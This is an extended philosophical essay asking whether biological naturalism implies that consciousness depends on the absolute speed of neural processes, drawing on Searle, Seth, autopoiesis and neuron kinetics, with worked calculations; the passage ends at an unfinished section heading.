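# Biological naturalism and the speed of ion channels, diffusion and metabolism

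## What it would mean for experience to depend on the speed of brain chemistry

Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on biological properties or processes, and that running the right computation is not enough to produce it. Its defenders point to features that brains have and computers lack, such as ion channels, diffusing chemical messengers and metabolism. All of these operate at characteristic speeds. A sodium channel opens in a fraction of a millisecond, and a potassium ion takes seconds to diffuse a tenth of a millimetre through water. If experience depends on such processes, it might also depend on their speed, so that a brain whose chemistry ran a thousand times faster would have a different experience, or none at all. Biological naturalists mostly leave open whether their view implies that experience depends on speed.

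### Consciousness, functionalism and two versions of biological naturalism

"Consciousness" here means experience as the philosopher Thomas Nagel described it: for a conscious organism, "there is something it is like to be that organism". *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, takes this formula as a baseline. It probably feels like something to be a bat, regardless of the bat's intelligence, and it probably feels like nothing to be a stone.

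The main rival to biological naturalism is functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how a system is organised and what its parts do, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately crude theory, on which pain is whatever state tends to be caused by bodily injury and to produce anxiety, wincing, and a desire to be rid of it. Some pattern of nerve activity plays that role in humans. If something else played it in a Martian with silicon insides, the Martian would also be in pain, according to this theory.

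Early functionalists wrote such roles down as a machine table, a list of rules of the form "if the machine is in this state and receives this input, it goes into that state and produces that output". The rules don't specify durations, so a machine that takes an hour to apply each rule satisfies the table as well as one that takes a nanosecond. A functionalist can count timing as part of what the parts do, but computational functionalism leaves it out. On this view, the organisation that matters is that of a computation in Alan Turing's 1930s sense, a step-by-step manipulation of symbols by fixed rules.

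In *Consciousness*, the philosopher John Searle (2000) gave the name "biological naturalism" to the thesis that brain processes cause conscious states and that these states are higher-level features of the brain. Similarly, chemical processes in the stomach cause digestion, which takes place in the stomach. The thesis allows that something other than a brain could cause consciousness if it had the causal powers to do so, where a thing's causal powers are what it can bring about because of its physical make-up.

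Seth uses the name "biological naturalism" differently, and his usage is now the common one. He holds that being alive is necessary for consciousness but may well not be sufficient. He also allows that life might not have to be carbon-based, so his version ties experience to whatever makes a thing alive rather than to the particular molecules in human neurons. Whether being alive requires processes to run at a particular speed is a further question.

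### How long things take in a neuron

A resting neuron keeps its interior about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. Signals from other neurons push that voltage up or down. If it rises far enough, sodium channels open, sodium ions rush in, and the voltage shoots up. The sodium channels then shut themselves off (inactivation), potassium channels open, potassium flows out, and the voltage falls back. This rise and fall is called a spike, or action potential. It travels down the axon, the neuron's output fibre, to a synapse (a junction with the next cell), where it triggers the release of a chemical transmitter. The transmitter crosses a narrow gap and opens channels in the next cell's membrane.

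Each of these steps has a time constant, the time it takes to get about 63 per cent of the way to its final value. For gating, the opening and closing of a channel, the equations of a cortical model in *The Impact of Frequency Scale on the Response Sensitivity and Reliability* give sodium channels a time constant of about 0.13 milliseconds for opening and 0.7 milliseconds for inactivation, at body temperature and a membrane voltage of −30 millivolts. Potassium channels are much slower, with a time constant of about 3.3 milliseconds near the top of the spike.

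These figures are only orders of magnitude. Almog, Barkai and colleagues (2018), in *Voltage-Gated Sodium Channels in Neocortical Pyramidal Neurons Display Cole-Moore Activation Kinetics*, recorded from rat cortical cells because it was unclear whether equations of this standard type suit neurons of the central nervous system. Speeds also differ between cell types. After a sodium channel inactivates, it needs time before it can open again, and *The volatile anesthetic isoflurane differentially inhibits voltage-gated sodium channel currents* reports recovery time constants of about 3 milliseconds in one class of inhibitory cell in the prefrontal cortex and 7.4 milliseconds in the pyramidal cells, the main excitatory type.

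Gating speed also affects the whole cell, because the duration of a spike depends on how fast sodium channels inactivate. *Warm Body Temperature Facilitates Energy Efficient Cortical Action Potentials* found that spikes in a model cortical neuron get shorter as the cell warms, but that their duration hardly changes with temperature if the speed of sodium inactivation stays fixed.

Synaptic currents cover a wider range. The transmitter glutamate acts on two main kinds of receptor channel, called AMPA and NMDA, and the transmitter GABA inhibits cells through a fast receptor called GABA-A. *Thalamic control of sensory processing and spindles* models a circuit in the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, using decay times of 1.74 milliseconds for AMPA currents, 8.3 for GABA-A and 43 for NMDA. Dayan and Abbott (2000) describe another GABA receptor, GABA-B, which acts indirectly and produces a slower,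 longer-lasting potassium current. The decay time depends mostly on how long the transmitter stays bound to its receptor (Roth and van Rossum, 2009), so evolution can tune it by changing the receptor.

Evolution has tuned the speed of brain chemistry a great deal, so that nominally the same process can run about forty times faster at some synapses than at others. According to *Acoustic trauma slows AMPA receptor‐mediated EPSCs in the auditory brainstem*, NMDA currents decay over about 100 milliseconds at certain synapses in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, about 50 at synapses from thalamus to cortex, and only about 2.5 in one auditory nucleus of mature mice.

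The membrane takes time to charge. It behaves like a capacitor with a leak, and its time constant is its capacitance multiplied by its resistance. *FGF14 Peptide Derivative Differentially Regulates Nav1.2 and Nav1.6 Function* models a hippocampal cell with a capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre and a resistance of 30,000 ohm square centimetres, which gives a time constant of 30 milliseconds. Inputs add up when they arrive well within that time of each other, but mostly don't when they are much further apart.

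Diffusion is different in kind, because it has no single time constant. A diffusing ion takes random steps, as many backwards as forwards, and so its typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of time. Along one direction, the average squared distance after a time *t* is 2*Dt*, where *D* is the diffusion coefficient. Turned round, this gives a rough time to cover a distance *x*:

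*t* = *x*² / 2*D*

For a small ion such as potassium in water, *D* is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second. Over 1 micrometre, roughly the width of a small nerve ending:

*t* = (10⁻⁶)² / (2 × 2 × 10⁻⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ seconds, or a quarter of a millisecond.

Over 100 micrometres:

*t* = (10⁻⁴)² / (2 × 2 × 10⁻⁹) = 2.5 seconds.

Diffusion time grows with the square of distance, so going a hundred times as far takes ten thousand times as long. Obstacles in brain tissue slow diffusion by a factor of two or three. Diffusion over a metre, the length of the longest human axons, would take about eight years. A spike moving at one metre per second, a modest speed, covers 100 micrometres in a tenth of a millisecond. This is why neurons use diffusion to cross a synaptic gap some 20 nanometres wide and electricity for anything longer.

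Energy supply is slower still. Membrane pumps push sodium back out of the cell and potassium back in, and they run on ATP, the molecule that powers work in cells. Brain tissue goes through its whole stock of ATP in about 20 seconds and has to keep remaking it from glucose and oxygen, which is one reason people faint within about ten seconds when blood stops reaching the brain.

The speeds of chemical processes in the brain, from sodium gating to ATP turnover, span a factor of about a hundred thousand. Brain chemistry therefore has no single speed, and anyone who thinks experience depends on its speed needs to say which process they mean and how much variation in that process is tolerable. If a mouse can have NMDA currents of 2.5 milliseconds in one place and 100 milliseconds in another, the tolerance for that process is either wide or different from region to region.

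### Four claims about speed

"Experience depends on how fast things happen" can mean several things, and it is easy to argue for one of them and conclude another.

On the order-only claim, experience depends on the sequence of a system's states and not on how long each state lasts. Anyone who identifies consciousness with running an algorithm has to accept this. Seth, who argues against that identification in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, notes that an algorithm stays the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between steps. If someone repeatedly paused a digital simulation of a brain, sometimes for a second and sometimes for a century, the order-only claim implies that the pauses would make no difference to any experience that the simulation has.

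The relative-rate claim is that the ratios between the speeds of a system's processes matter. The interrupted simulation fails this condition because it goes through the right states but holds some of them far longer than others. Similarly, a recorded melody keeps its rhythm when played at double speed but loses it when random pauses are inserted. In real neurons it is hard to change the ratios without changing the order of events, because the order usually depends on which process is faster. If potassium channels opened before sodium channels, there would be no spike. The ratios can be changed cleanly without affecting the order only in a machine such as a digital computer, whose steps follow one another however long each takes.

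The process claim is that experience needs a certain kind of physical process, whatever its speed. An electronic circuit that reproduced every voltage in a brain at exactly the right millisecond would have the right order, ratios and speeds, but no ions would pass through proteins and nothing in it would metabolise. Someone who holds that experience needs those processes will say that the circuit has no experience, despite its exact timing.

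Finally, the absolute-rate claim is that experience depends on the speeds themselves, measured in seconds. Someone who holds it might say that NMDA currents have to last tens of milliseconds, and that if they lasted tens of microseconds, the experience would change or vanish, even if everything else in the brain sped up to match.

If only the order of events matters, then the relative-rate, absolute-rate and process claims are all false. Those three are compatible with each other, and a biological naturalist could hold all of them or just the process claim. Seth distinguishes two scenarios that partly match these claims. In his weak substrate-dependent scenario, consciousness depends on things like continuous change, electric fields and fine-grained timing relations, which can be described without naming a material. In his strong scenario, which his own argument leans towards, it depends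 on properties of living material itself, including metabolism. The strong scenario is a process claim. The weak one could include a relative-rate or an absolute-rate claim, since "timing relations" might mean that one event takes a tenth as long as another or that it takes three milliseconds.

### Running everything *k* times faster

A short piece of mathematics separates the absolute-rate claim from the rest. Let *x* stand for the complete state of a system at a moment: every voltage, every concentration, the fraction of channels open at each spot. Suppose that the present state fixes how the state changes, so that

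d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*).

Now define a second history, *y*(*t*) = *x*(*kt*), which at any time *t* has reached the point that the first history reaches at *kt*. By the chain rule,

d*y*/d*t* = *k* · *x*′(*kt*) = *k* · *f*(*x*(*kt*)) = *k* · *f*(*y*).

So if *x*(*t*) solves the original equation, *y*(*t*) = *x*(*kt*) solves the same equation with the right-hand side multiplied by *k*. The second system goes through the same states in the same order, *k* times faster. With *k* = 1,000, sodium gating takes 0.13 microseconds and an NMDA current decays in 43 microseconds. The decay still takes about 330 times as long as the gating.

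Multiplying every rate in the standard equations for neurons by *k* makes the modelled neuron pass through the same states *k* times faster. In the version from the Swiss university EPFL, the fraction *m* of open gates of one type changes at the rate α(1 − *m*) − β*m*, where α is the rate at which closed gates open, β is the rate at which open gates close, and both depend on the voltage. The time constant is 1/(α + β), so multiplying α and β by *k* makes the gate *k* times faster. To speed up the membrane voltage equally, one must also multiply all the currents by *k* or divide the capacitance by *k*. Diffusion coefficients and the rates of metabolic reactions need the same factor. Channels open and close at random, but this changes little, because if their chances of opening and closing per second are multiplied by *k*, the same sequences of events keep the same probabilities and happen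 *k* times faster.

If even one process stays at its old speed, the identity no longer applies, because the system has a different *f* and will in general take a different path. The identity therefore doesn't cover heating a brain, which speeds up different processes by different factors. Biologists describe the effect of heat by a Q10, the factor by which a process speeds up when the temperature rises by 10 °C. The cortical model in *The Impact of Frequency Scale on the Response Sensitivity and Reliability* gives all its gating rates a Q10 of 2.3, so warming from 23 to 37 °C makes every gate about 3.2 times faster, but the equation for charging the membrane does not include this factor.

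If a brain runs a thousand times faster but its inputs arrive at their usual pace, its path will differ from the original, because each second of sound will now span brain activity that used to take a quarter of an hour. To keep the path the same, the thought experiment has to speed up the body and its surroundings along with the brain, or else consider a stretch of experience, such as a dream, in which inputs matter little.

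None of this proves that the experience stays the same. The identity is about states and their order, so someone who holds the absolute-rate claim can accept it and still insist that the fast version feels different or feels like nothing. But the fast version goes through the same states in the same order, so they need some other reason to think the experience differs.

### A sped-up brain and a fast circuit

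Two systems, one imagined and one real, make the four claims easier to tell apart. The first is a uniformly sped-up brain, in which every process runs faster by the same factor. Building one would require different laws of physics, so the idea is also called rescaled physics. The second is an accelerated analog circuit, which engineers do build. It is an electronic circuit whose voltages and currents follow equations for neurons, but many times faster than neurons do.

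An analog circuit is a better test than an ordinary computer. Seth objects to digital computation partly because it has only sequence, while living things exist in continuous physical time. An analog circuit also exists in continuous physical time, and its voltages rise and decay in the ratios given by the equations. Seth treats analog and brain-inspired hardware as more closely tied to its material than ordinary computing is. So if the circuit lacks experience, the reason can't be that it merely steps through symbols.

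| What experience needs, on each claim | Uniformly sped-up brain | Accelerated analog circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Order-only: the same sequence of states | Yes | Yes, for the quantities in its equations |
| Relative-rate: the same ratios between speeds | Yes | Yes, for the processes in its equations |
| Process: the same kind of physical process | Yes | No, if that means ion channels, diffusing chemicals or metabolism |
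| Absolute-rate: the same speeds in seconds | No | No |

The "yes" entries for the circuit are generous, because they cover only what its designers put into the equations, and a real neuron does much else. Even so, the two columns differ in one row, though they match in the row about speed in seconds. Someone who thinks the sped-up brain would be conscious and the circuit would not is relying on the process claim, or on something the equations left out. The circuit's speed can't be their reason, because the sped-up brain is just as fast.

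Few authors state the absolute-rate claim outright. This may be partly because biological naturalism is often vague. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes that it is often unclear which property of animals computers are supposed to lack, or why it matters. He separates a version on which computers can never match what conscious animals do, at least in broad outline, from a version on which they might match it and still lack some necessary low-level process. On the first version, a uniform speed-up seems harmless, since a sped-up animal in a sped-up world does everything the original did. The second leaves more room for the absolute-rate claim, because if fine physical detail matters for its own sake, a duration in milliseconds could be one of the details that matter, though it need not be.

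What a view implies about speed therefore depends on the reasons behind it, and we can ask whether each reason would still hold if every process ran *k* times faster. One reason Seth gives for saying that brain activity is anchored in continuous time is that living systems must continuously resist decay. In a uniformly sped-up organism, decay and repair both run *k* times faster, so if repair kept ahead of decay before, it still does. Seth's point counts against the order-only claim, because a cell would die if its repairs stopped for a century while its decay went on. But it doesn't support the idea that the repairs must take a particular number of seconds.

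## Searle: the brain's causal powers and whether they include its speed

John Searle, who gave biological naturalism its name, argued that minds depend on the brain's causal powers and not on any program the brain might run. What a physical thing can do often depends on how fast it works, so "causal powers" might well include speed. Searle doesn't address that question, so readers have to infer the answer from his argument and from scattered remarks about firing rates, temperature and silicon.

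### The argument from causal powers

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, attacked what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he gives answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

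Four years later, in a series of radio lectures published as *Minds, Brains and Science* (1984), Searle set out the argument in four premises. They are that brains cause minds, that syntax (the formal arrangement of symbols) is not enough for semantics (their meaning), that a program consists only of syntax, and that minds have meaningful contents. The last three premises imply that no program is sufficient for a mind. The first, he says, implies that anything else that caused minds would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's.

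He regards this last step as trivial. If a petrol engine drives a car at seventy-five miles an hour, a diesel engine that does the same must have at least as much power. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he hoped that the point sounded tautological, and he limited it to the "relevant" powers. But a tautology can't show which of a brain's powers, such as conducting electricity, warming a skull or running at a certain pace, help to cause a mind.

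Searle's argument rules out the claim that the right order of events is enough to produce a mind. One reply to the Chinese room was that a program might simulate every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered with a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, where each connection stands for a synapse. The pipes go through the right sequence, but neither they nor the man understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation captures only "the formal shadow cast by the sequence of synapses" and leaves out the brain's ability to produce mental states. Real pipes would be very slow, but Searle doesn't use their slowness as an objection.

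Searle suggests that mental states are as likely to depend on "the specific biochemistry" of their origins as lactation and photosynthesis are, and nobody expects a computer simulation of either to produce milk or sugar. Elsewhere he compares them to digestion and the secretion of bile. These comparisons make it plausible that the physical process matters, but they leave open which features of the process matter.

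### What he says about firing rates

Searle comes closest to tying experience to speed in the introduction to *Minds, Brains and Science*. On what Searle calls the traditional account of the brain, the senses convert light, sound, pressure and all other stimuli into one medium, variable rates of neuron firing. On this account, those rates produce the smell of a rose, the taste of onions and the thought of a mathematical formula. A firing rate is a number of spikes per second, so one could read this as a claim about absolute rates.

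Searle's claim about firing rates is more naturally read as a claim about what makes experiences differ. He wants to explain the variety of mental life, and he says that the rates produce it in different circuits, "relative to different local conditions in the brain". He then asks what makes seeing different from hearing, and answers that it depends on where in the brain the signals go. He guesses that if signals from the ear went to the visual cortex, the person would see them, much as a punch in the eye makes people see a flash. The same firing rate would then accompany different experiences in different circuits.

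He doesn't know what the local conditions are, but a cell's membrane time constant is a good candidate. Take a cell with a time constant of 30 milliseconds and give it brief inputs 80 times a second, or one every 12.5 milliseconds. When each input arrives, the voltage change from the one before has decayed to

*e*^(−12.5/30) ≈ 0.66

of its size, so the inputs pile up. At 5 inputs a second the gap is 200 milliseconds, only about 0.1 per cent remains, and they don't. If everything ran a thousand times faster, the 80 inputs a second would become 80,000, the gap would be 12.5 microseconds and the time constant 30 microseconds. The remaining fraction would still be 0.66. What a firing rate does to a cell like this depends on the rate multiplied by the time constant, and a uniform speed-up leaves that product alone.

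Rapaport (1988), an early critic, didn't take the passage to be about speed either. In *To Think or Not to Think*, he quoted it without the words about circuits and local conditions, which makes it sound more like a claim about rates as such. But he asked only whether the common medium might serve as a kind of language of thought, and whether Searle was reducing the mental to the biological.

In his 2000 review, Searle describes a tentative hypothesis of the biologist Francis Crick that consciousness is correlated with neurons firing in synchrony about 40 times a second, or once every 25 milliseconds, in connections between the thalamus and the cortex. But Searle uses the hypothesis only to illustrate how a researcher might find a correlate of consciousness and then test whether it is a cause. He prefers to look for whatever large-scale activity distinguishes a barely awake brain from one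 in dreamless sleep, and he doesn't specify a frequency for that activity.

In the same review, Searle writes that any sufficient cause of consciousness would presumably work only in a subject who was alive and whose brain was active enough and at an appropriate temperature. Temperature affects the pace of brain chemistry, so this is the nearest he gets to a speed requirement, but he treats it as a background condition, like being alive. A brain might need the right temperature because heat speeds up its processes unequally or because heat damages proteins, and neither reason requires any process to last a particular number of milliseconds.

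When Searle mentions speed explicitly, he dismisses it, saying in his 1984 lectures that his case against thinking computers has nothing to do with how fast they calculate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, a functionalist, later replied that speed does matter to minds, but he meant speed relative to events in the world. If Searle is right, no speed can turn a program into a mind, but it doesn't follow that a system with the right physical processes could run at any speed and still have one.

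These remarks are about differences in rate between circuits and between moments. None of them specifies how fast, in seconds, a conscious brain must work.

### Silicon, green slime and the paralysed patient

Critics often took Searle to believe that only neurons can think. In the letter to The New York Review of Books, he denied thinking that a computer would lack consciousness because it was made of transistors. In 1980 he had allowed that Martians might have mental states even if their brains were made of different stuff. He called this an empirical question, like whether something with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's could carry out photosynthesis. In the 1984 lectures, the Martians have heads full of green slime, which only needs the right causal powers to produce a mind.

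Searle's view of silicon seems to have hardened over time. In *Scientific American* (1990), he wrote that, for all anyone knew, it might be possible or impossible to make a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. Two years later, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he called it empirically absurd to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons. He still insisted that this was a factual claim that nobody could establish by argument alone.

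Both chips and vacuum tubes can switch far faster than neurons can fire. In his short 1990 article, Searle didn't add that they would have to be slowed to the brain's pace. This is only an omission, but a speed requirement would have been an obvious thing to mention if he had thought that milliseconds were essential.

*The Rediscovery of the Mind* also describes a thought experiment in which your brain is deteriorating and you are going blind, so doctors replace the failing parts with silicon chips until only chips are left. Searle describes three possible outcomes. In the first, your mental life carries on as before. In the second, your experience gradually shrinks while your behaviour stays normal, so you might see nothing but hear your own voice say, without your control, that there is a red object in front of you. In the third, your experience survives but the chips fail to drive your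 muscles, and you are paralysed while you hear the doctors conclude that you have no mental life left.

Functionalists use similar replacement stories to argue for the opposite view. Searle uses his to distinguish the power to produce mental states from the power to produce behaviour. The two go together in a healthy brain, but he thinks it is conceptually possible to have one without the other.

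If your neurons ran a thousand times slower while the world kept its usual pace, you couldn't catch a ball or follow a conversation, so speed is plainly one of the powers that produce ordinary behaviour. On Searle's view, though, that alone gives us no reason yet to think you would have no experience, since you might be conscious but unable to respond, like the paralysed patient. Likewise, a sped-up brain in a sped-up body could behave normally for its world, but that wouldn't prove it was conscious.

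### From biochemistry to speed

Someone might still try to get a speed requirement out of Searle's position as follows:

1. Experience depends on the specific biochemistry of the brain.
2. That biochemistry runs at particular speeds.
3. So experience depends on those speeds.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Haemoglobin is red and carries oxygen in the blood, but its redness doesn't carry the oxygen. The argument needs a further premise, such as that a process matching the brain's biochemistry in everything except speed would lack some power that experience requires. Searle doesn't supply that premise in any of these works.

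In the actual world, chemistry largely fixes speed, which makes the gap easy to overlook. The same molecules in the same conditions react at the same rates, so nobody could build a thousandfold faster brain out of ordinary neurons. If experience required human molecules at body temperature, every conscious being would run at roughly human speed, but that speed would still be a by-product unless it helped produce the experience. Searle doesn't require human molecules, however. A different chemistry will usually have different reaction rates, so green slime would match the brain's timing only by luck or design.

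His biological comparisons don't supply the premise either. A leaf in dim light still makes sugar, just more slowly. A python can take days to digest a meal that a human would digest in hours, but both processes are digestion. Rates do matter in these cases, but only relative to other rates. To grow, a plant has to make sugar faster than it uses it up, and a python has to digest its prey before the prey rots.

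The engine comparison is more relevant to speed, because an engine's power is the energy it delivers per second. But the diesel engine needs that much power only because Searle specified the effect as a speed, seventy-five miles an hour. A weaker engine could still get the car to the next town. The comparison therefore supports a speed requirement for consciousness only if experience is more like driving at seventy-five than like reaching the next town, which is the point in dispute.

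A defender of the absolute-rate claim could object that milk and sugar are products, which outlast the process that made them, whereas experience exists only while the brain is active. Searle would agree with this description. He writes that consciousness is a state that the brain is in, as liquidity is a state of water, and not a fluid that the brain squirts out. Liquidity does seem to depend on speed, since water stops being a liquid when heat makes its molecules move fast enough to escape from one another.

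But liquidity, too, depends on ratios. If every molecule moves *k* times faster along the same path, its kinetic energy, half its mass times its speed squared, rises by a factor of *k*². Its accelerations rise by the same factor, so the forces between molecules must be *k*² times stronger to keep them on those paths, and pulling two molecules apart takes *k*² times as much energy. The balance between motion and attraction is unchanged, so the water stays liquid. Ordinary heating makes water boil because it raises the energy of motion without strengthening the attraction. So even Searle's favourite model for how brains give rise to minds supports, at most, the relative-rate claim.

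Searle's position is compatible with the absolute-rate claim, since a required speed could be among the brain's relevant powers, but it gives no reason to believe that speed is one of them. He also doesn't hold the strictest form of the process claim, because he accepts that other chemistries, and perhaps silicon, could produce minds if they had the brain's power to cause them.

### Finding out which powers count

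The journal printed replies alongside Searle's 1980 article, and several commentators asked what hardware a thinking machine would need. A psychologist complained that Searle never said whether the right kind of stuff was groups of cells, single neurons, protein molecules or atoms. The psychologist argued that whichever level Searle picked, someone could simulate it using what he would call the wrong stuff. A computer scientist accepted that important processes might go on inside neurons, and thought that experiments could settle this, but considered it mere mysticism to say that no model of those processes could ever be enough.

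One philosopher of science who sided with Searle against strong AI still doubted that anyone could yet say much about building a thinking machine. In this philosopher's view, physics and neuroscience describe the structure of the brain's causal network, including its timing, but not what the events in that network are in themselves. Rates are part of that structure, so a complete list of them would still leave out whatever makes some brain events experiences.

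Rapaport objected to Searle's use of the word "cause". Searle says that brain processes cause minds in the same sense that the behaviour of molecules causes a table's solidity. Rapaport replied that these are more like two descriptions of one event than a cause and its effect. He compared the mind to Hamlet, the brain to Laurence Olivier, and the working mind to Olivier playing Hamlet. Other actors can play Hamlet, and Rapaport thought that computers could likewise have minds. If he is right, the brain's speed matters only if the mind requires it, just as an actor's pace matters only if the part requires it.

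Searle answers the demand for a method by saying that ordinary science can find the relevant powers. In the 2000 review he sets out three steps: find the brain events that go with consciousness, test whether they cause it, and develop a theory of how. To test a suspected cause, researchers would remove it and see whether the subject loses consciousness, then produce it in an unconscious subject and see whether consciousness returns. His model is Ignaz Semmelweis, the Viennese doctor who noticed in the 1840s that women examined by students who had just come from the autopsy room died unusually often of fever. He made the students wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and the death rate fell sharply, before there was a germ theory to explain why.

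This is a reasonable answer to the charge of mysticism, and it could well show which processes a human brain needs. It is less useful for testing whether their speed matters. Semmelweis could change handwashing alone, but nobody can make all of a brain's processes run faster by the same factor without changing anything else.

The three-step method is also less useful for silicon. Researchers judge whether a subject is conscious largely by what the subject says and does, but in one of Searle's own silicon cases the patient's voice keeps reporting visual experiences that the patient no longer has. Another of the 1980 commentators asked how he would know that he had built a silicon mind without some abstract description of what it shared with a carbon one. Even if the three steps picked out a particular pattern of firing in the thalamus and cortex, an engineer would still need to know whether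 a chip had to reproduce the movement of ions, the voltages, the ratios between their timings or the timings in milliseconds. The engineer couldn't learn this from experiments in which all of these change together.

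## Metabolism and self-maintenance as the basis of mind

Searle left neuroscience to find out which of the brain's powers produce a mind. Other biological naturalists propose a living thing's power to maintain itself. On their view, mind arises from what every cell does when it takes in food, replaces worn parts and maintains its boundary. Metabolism, the network of chemical reactions that makes this possible, usually can't stop for long without killing the organism. If experience depends on metabolism, it might also need metabolism to run at a certain pace.

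### Life as the beginning of mind

Seth opens his positive case for biological naturalism with a line from the philosopher Hans Jonas: "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". Unlike a stone, which can persist without doing anything, an organism keeps its form only by exchanging its matter with its surroundings, so it always needs more matter from outside. Jonas saw the first trace of mind in this need, because things can go well or badly for something that has to work to keep existing.

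In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela (1980) tried to define the kind of system that does this. Humberto Maturana, a Chilean biologist, recalls his medical students asking what living things acquired when life began and have kept ever since. He could list features such as growth, heredity and reproduction, but he couldn't tell when the list was complete without already knowing what a living system was. By 1969 his answer was a circular process in which a living system produces the components that make it up.

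He and Francisco Varela named this autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes components, and those components "continuously regenerate" the network (quoted in *Autopoiesis and Critical Social Systems Theory*, 2010). The components also form the system's boundary. In a cell, for example, enzymes help build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to react. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than itself.

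The definition of autopoiesis specifies no material, and its only reference to time is the word "continuously". The first model of autopoiesis was a computer program, which Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) presented in *Autopoiesis* as a minimal case. Particles move on a grid. A catalyst turns pairs of them into links, the links join into a chain that can close around the catalyst, and any link may fall apart at random. When a link in the ring breaks, newer links from inside can drift into the gap and close it. Time in the model is counted in program steps, and the ring lasts if the catalyst makes enough links per step to replace the ones that break. A faster computer would finish the simulation sooner without changing what happens in it. Maturana and Varela reserved the word "living" for autopoietic systems in physical space, so by their standard the ring is only a model of life.

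Autopoiesis depends on parts breaking down, since a system whose parts never did would have nothing to remake. Bich and Arnellos argue in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology* that autopoiesis necessarily involves instability as well as self-production.

Maturana concluded that living is a process of cognition. The philosopher Evan Thompson developed this idea in *Mind in Life* (2007), arguing that mind has the same basic organisation as life, in a richer form. A bacterium that swims towards sugar treats it as food, but the sugar is food only because the bacterium's metabolism needs it. The bacterium must reach the sugar before its reserves run out, but this only constrains how fast it swims relative to how fast it burns fuel.

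Cognition in this thin sense may involve no experience. Seth doesn't accept biopsychism, the view that everything alive is conscious, and he leaves open which living things are conscious.

### Seth's path from perception to the cell

Seth starts from predictive processing, a theory of perception in which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals. The brain compares the signals it expected with the ones that arrive, and uses the difference, the prediction error, to correct the guess. Its current best guess is what a person consciously sees. The brain can also reduce the error by acting, a process called active inference. For instance, it can turn the head until the expected view appears.

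Seth then applies the theory to the inside of the body. The brain receives signals about temperature, blood pressure and blood chemistry, and it needs to control these quantities more than to know them. Its predictions can therefore serve as targets. If the brain predicts a temperature of 37 °C and the body is colder, shivering can make the prediction come true. Seth thinks that emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from the inside. That would explain why they feel good or bad, whereas visual experience is mainly of objects in space. He suggests that a bare feeling of being alive may underlie emotions and moods.

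Regulation has to happen within a limited time. When a person stands up, blood starts to pool in the legs, and the body has to raise its blood pressure before the brain runs short of oxygen. Other processes in the body set this deadline, so if the pooling, the correction and the brain's use of oxygen all sped up equally, the correction would still arrive in time.

Seth then extends his argument from the body to the cell. He argues that the drive to stay alive doesn't stop at any particular level, because every neuron also has to maintain itself. An engineer can say where a computer's software ends and its hardware begins, but Seth sees no such line in a neuron, whose signalling and self-maintenance are parts of the same chemistry.

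To connect cells with perception, he turns to the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. A living thing survives only in a small range of conditions, so it has to avoid conditions that would be improbable for a thing of its kind. The improbability of a sensory signal *s* is its surprisal, −ln *p*(*s*), which is large when the probability *p*(*s*) is small. An organism can't measure surprisal directly, but it can in principle work with a related quantity, the variational free energy *F*:

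*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*

*D* measures how far the organism's guess about the causes of *s* is from the best possible guess. Since *D* is never negative, *F* is never smaller than the surprisal, so an organism that keeps *F* low also keeps surprisal low. Under some standard mathematical assumptions, lowering *F* amounts to reducing prediction error. A cell that preserves its membrane and a brain that perceives a cup would then be following the same principle. Seth goes further and suggests that the free energy in metabolism and in perception is in some physical sense the same, although he acknowledges that researchers still dispute this.

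*F* is calculated from probabilities and has no unit of time. If all of an organism's processes sped up equally, it would pass through the same states in the same proportions, so its average surprisal wouldn't change. How quickly it has to lower *F* depends on how quickly its surroundings raise it. The physics that Seth cites to link metabolism with inference doesn't set a speed either. One of the results, the Jarzynski equality, relates the work needed to move a system from one state to another to the difference in thermodynamic free energy between them, and it holds however fast the move happens. Moving the system too fast wastes energy, but what counts as too fast depends on how quickly the system settles by itself.

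### A million years between steps

Seth's argument about time doesn't depend on any of this theory. He argues that a living system, unlike an algorithm, can't wait a million years between steps. The second law of thermodynamics pushes a living system towards disorder, so it has to keep turning food into waste and using the energy for repairs. If a cell stopped its repairs for a century while its decay continued, it would disintegrate before it could resume them.

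This is a real difference between cells and algorithms, but it doesn't yet show anything about experience. A digital simulation of a cell can include decay as well as repair, and pausing it for a century doesn't harm the simulated cell, because the simulated decay pauses too. Someone who accepts the order-only claim will say the same about a simulated brain. Seth answers, as Searle does, that simulating a process isn't the same as carrying it out, but this answer relies on the process claim. Seth's argument about time therefore counts against the order-only claim for people who already think that experience requires real self-maintenance, but gives others little reason to reject it.

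Seth points out that computers also have to resist decay. In ordinary computer memory, each bit is a charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip typically rewrites every bit about every 64 milliseconds. If a program waited a century between two steps, the hardware would have to refresh its memory about fifty billion times. The required refresh rate depends on how fast the charge leaks, so a capacitor that leaked half as fast would need refreshing half as often.

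Frozen embryos also show that a living thing can survive a very long pause in self-repair if its decay pauses too. In liquid nitrogen, at −196 °C, an embryo's repairs stop, and so does nearly all of its decay. Clinics have thawed human embryos after about thirty years, and some have grown into healthy babies. An embryo at that stage has no nervous system, so the example concerns life and not consciousness.

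Seth adds that experience flows and doesn't jump from one state to the next. But a brain with every process sped up equally would change just as smoothly, so the flow of experience doesn't favour any particular speed.

### Repair and decay at *k* times the speed

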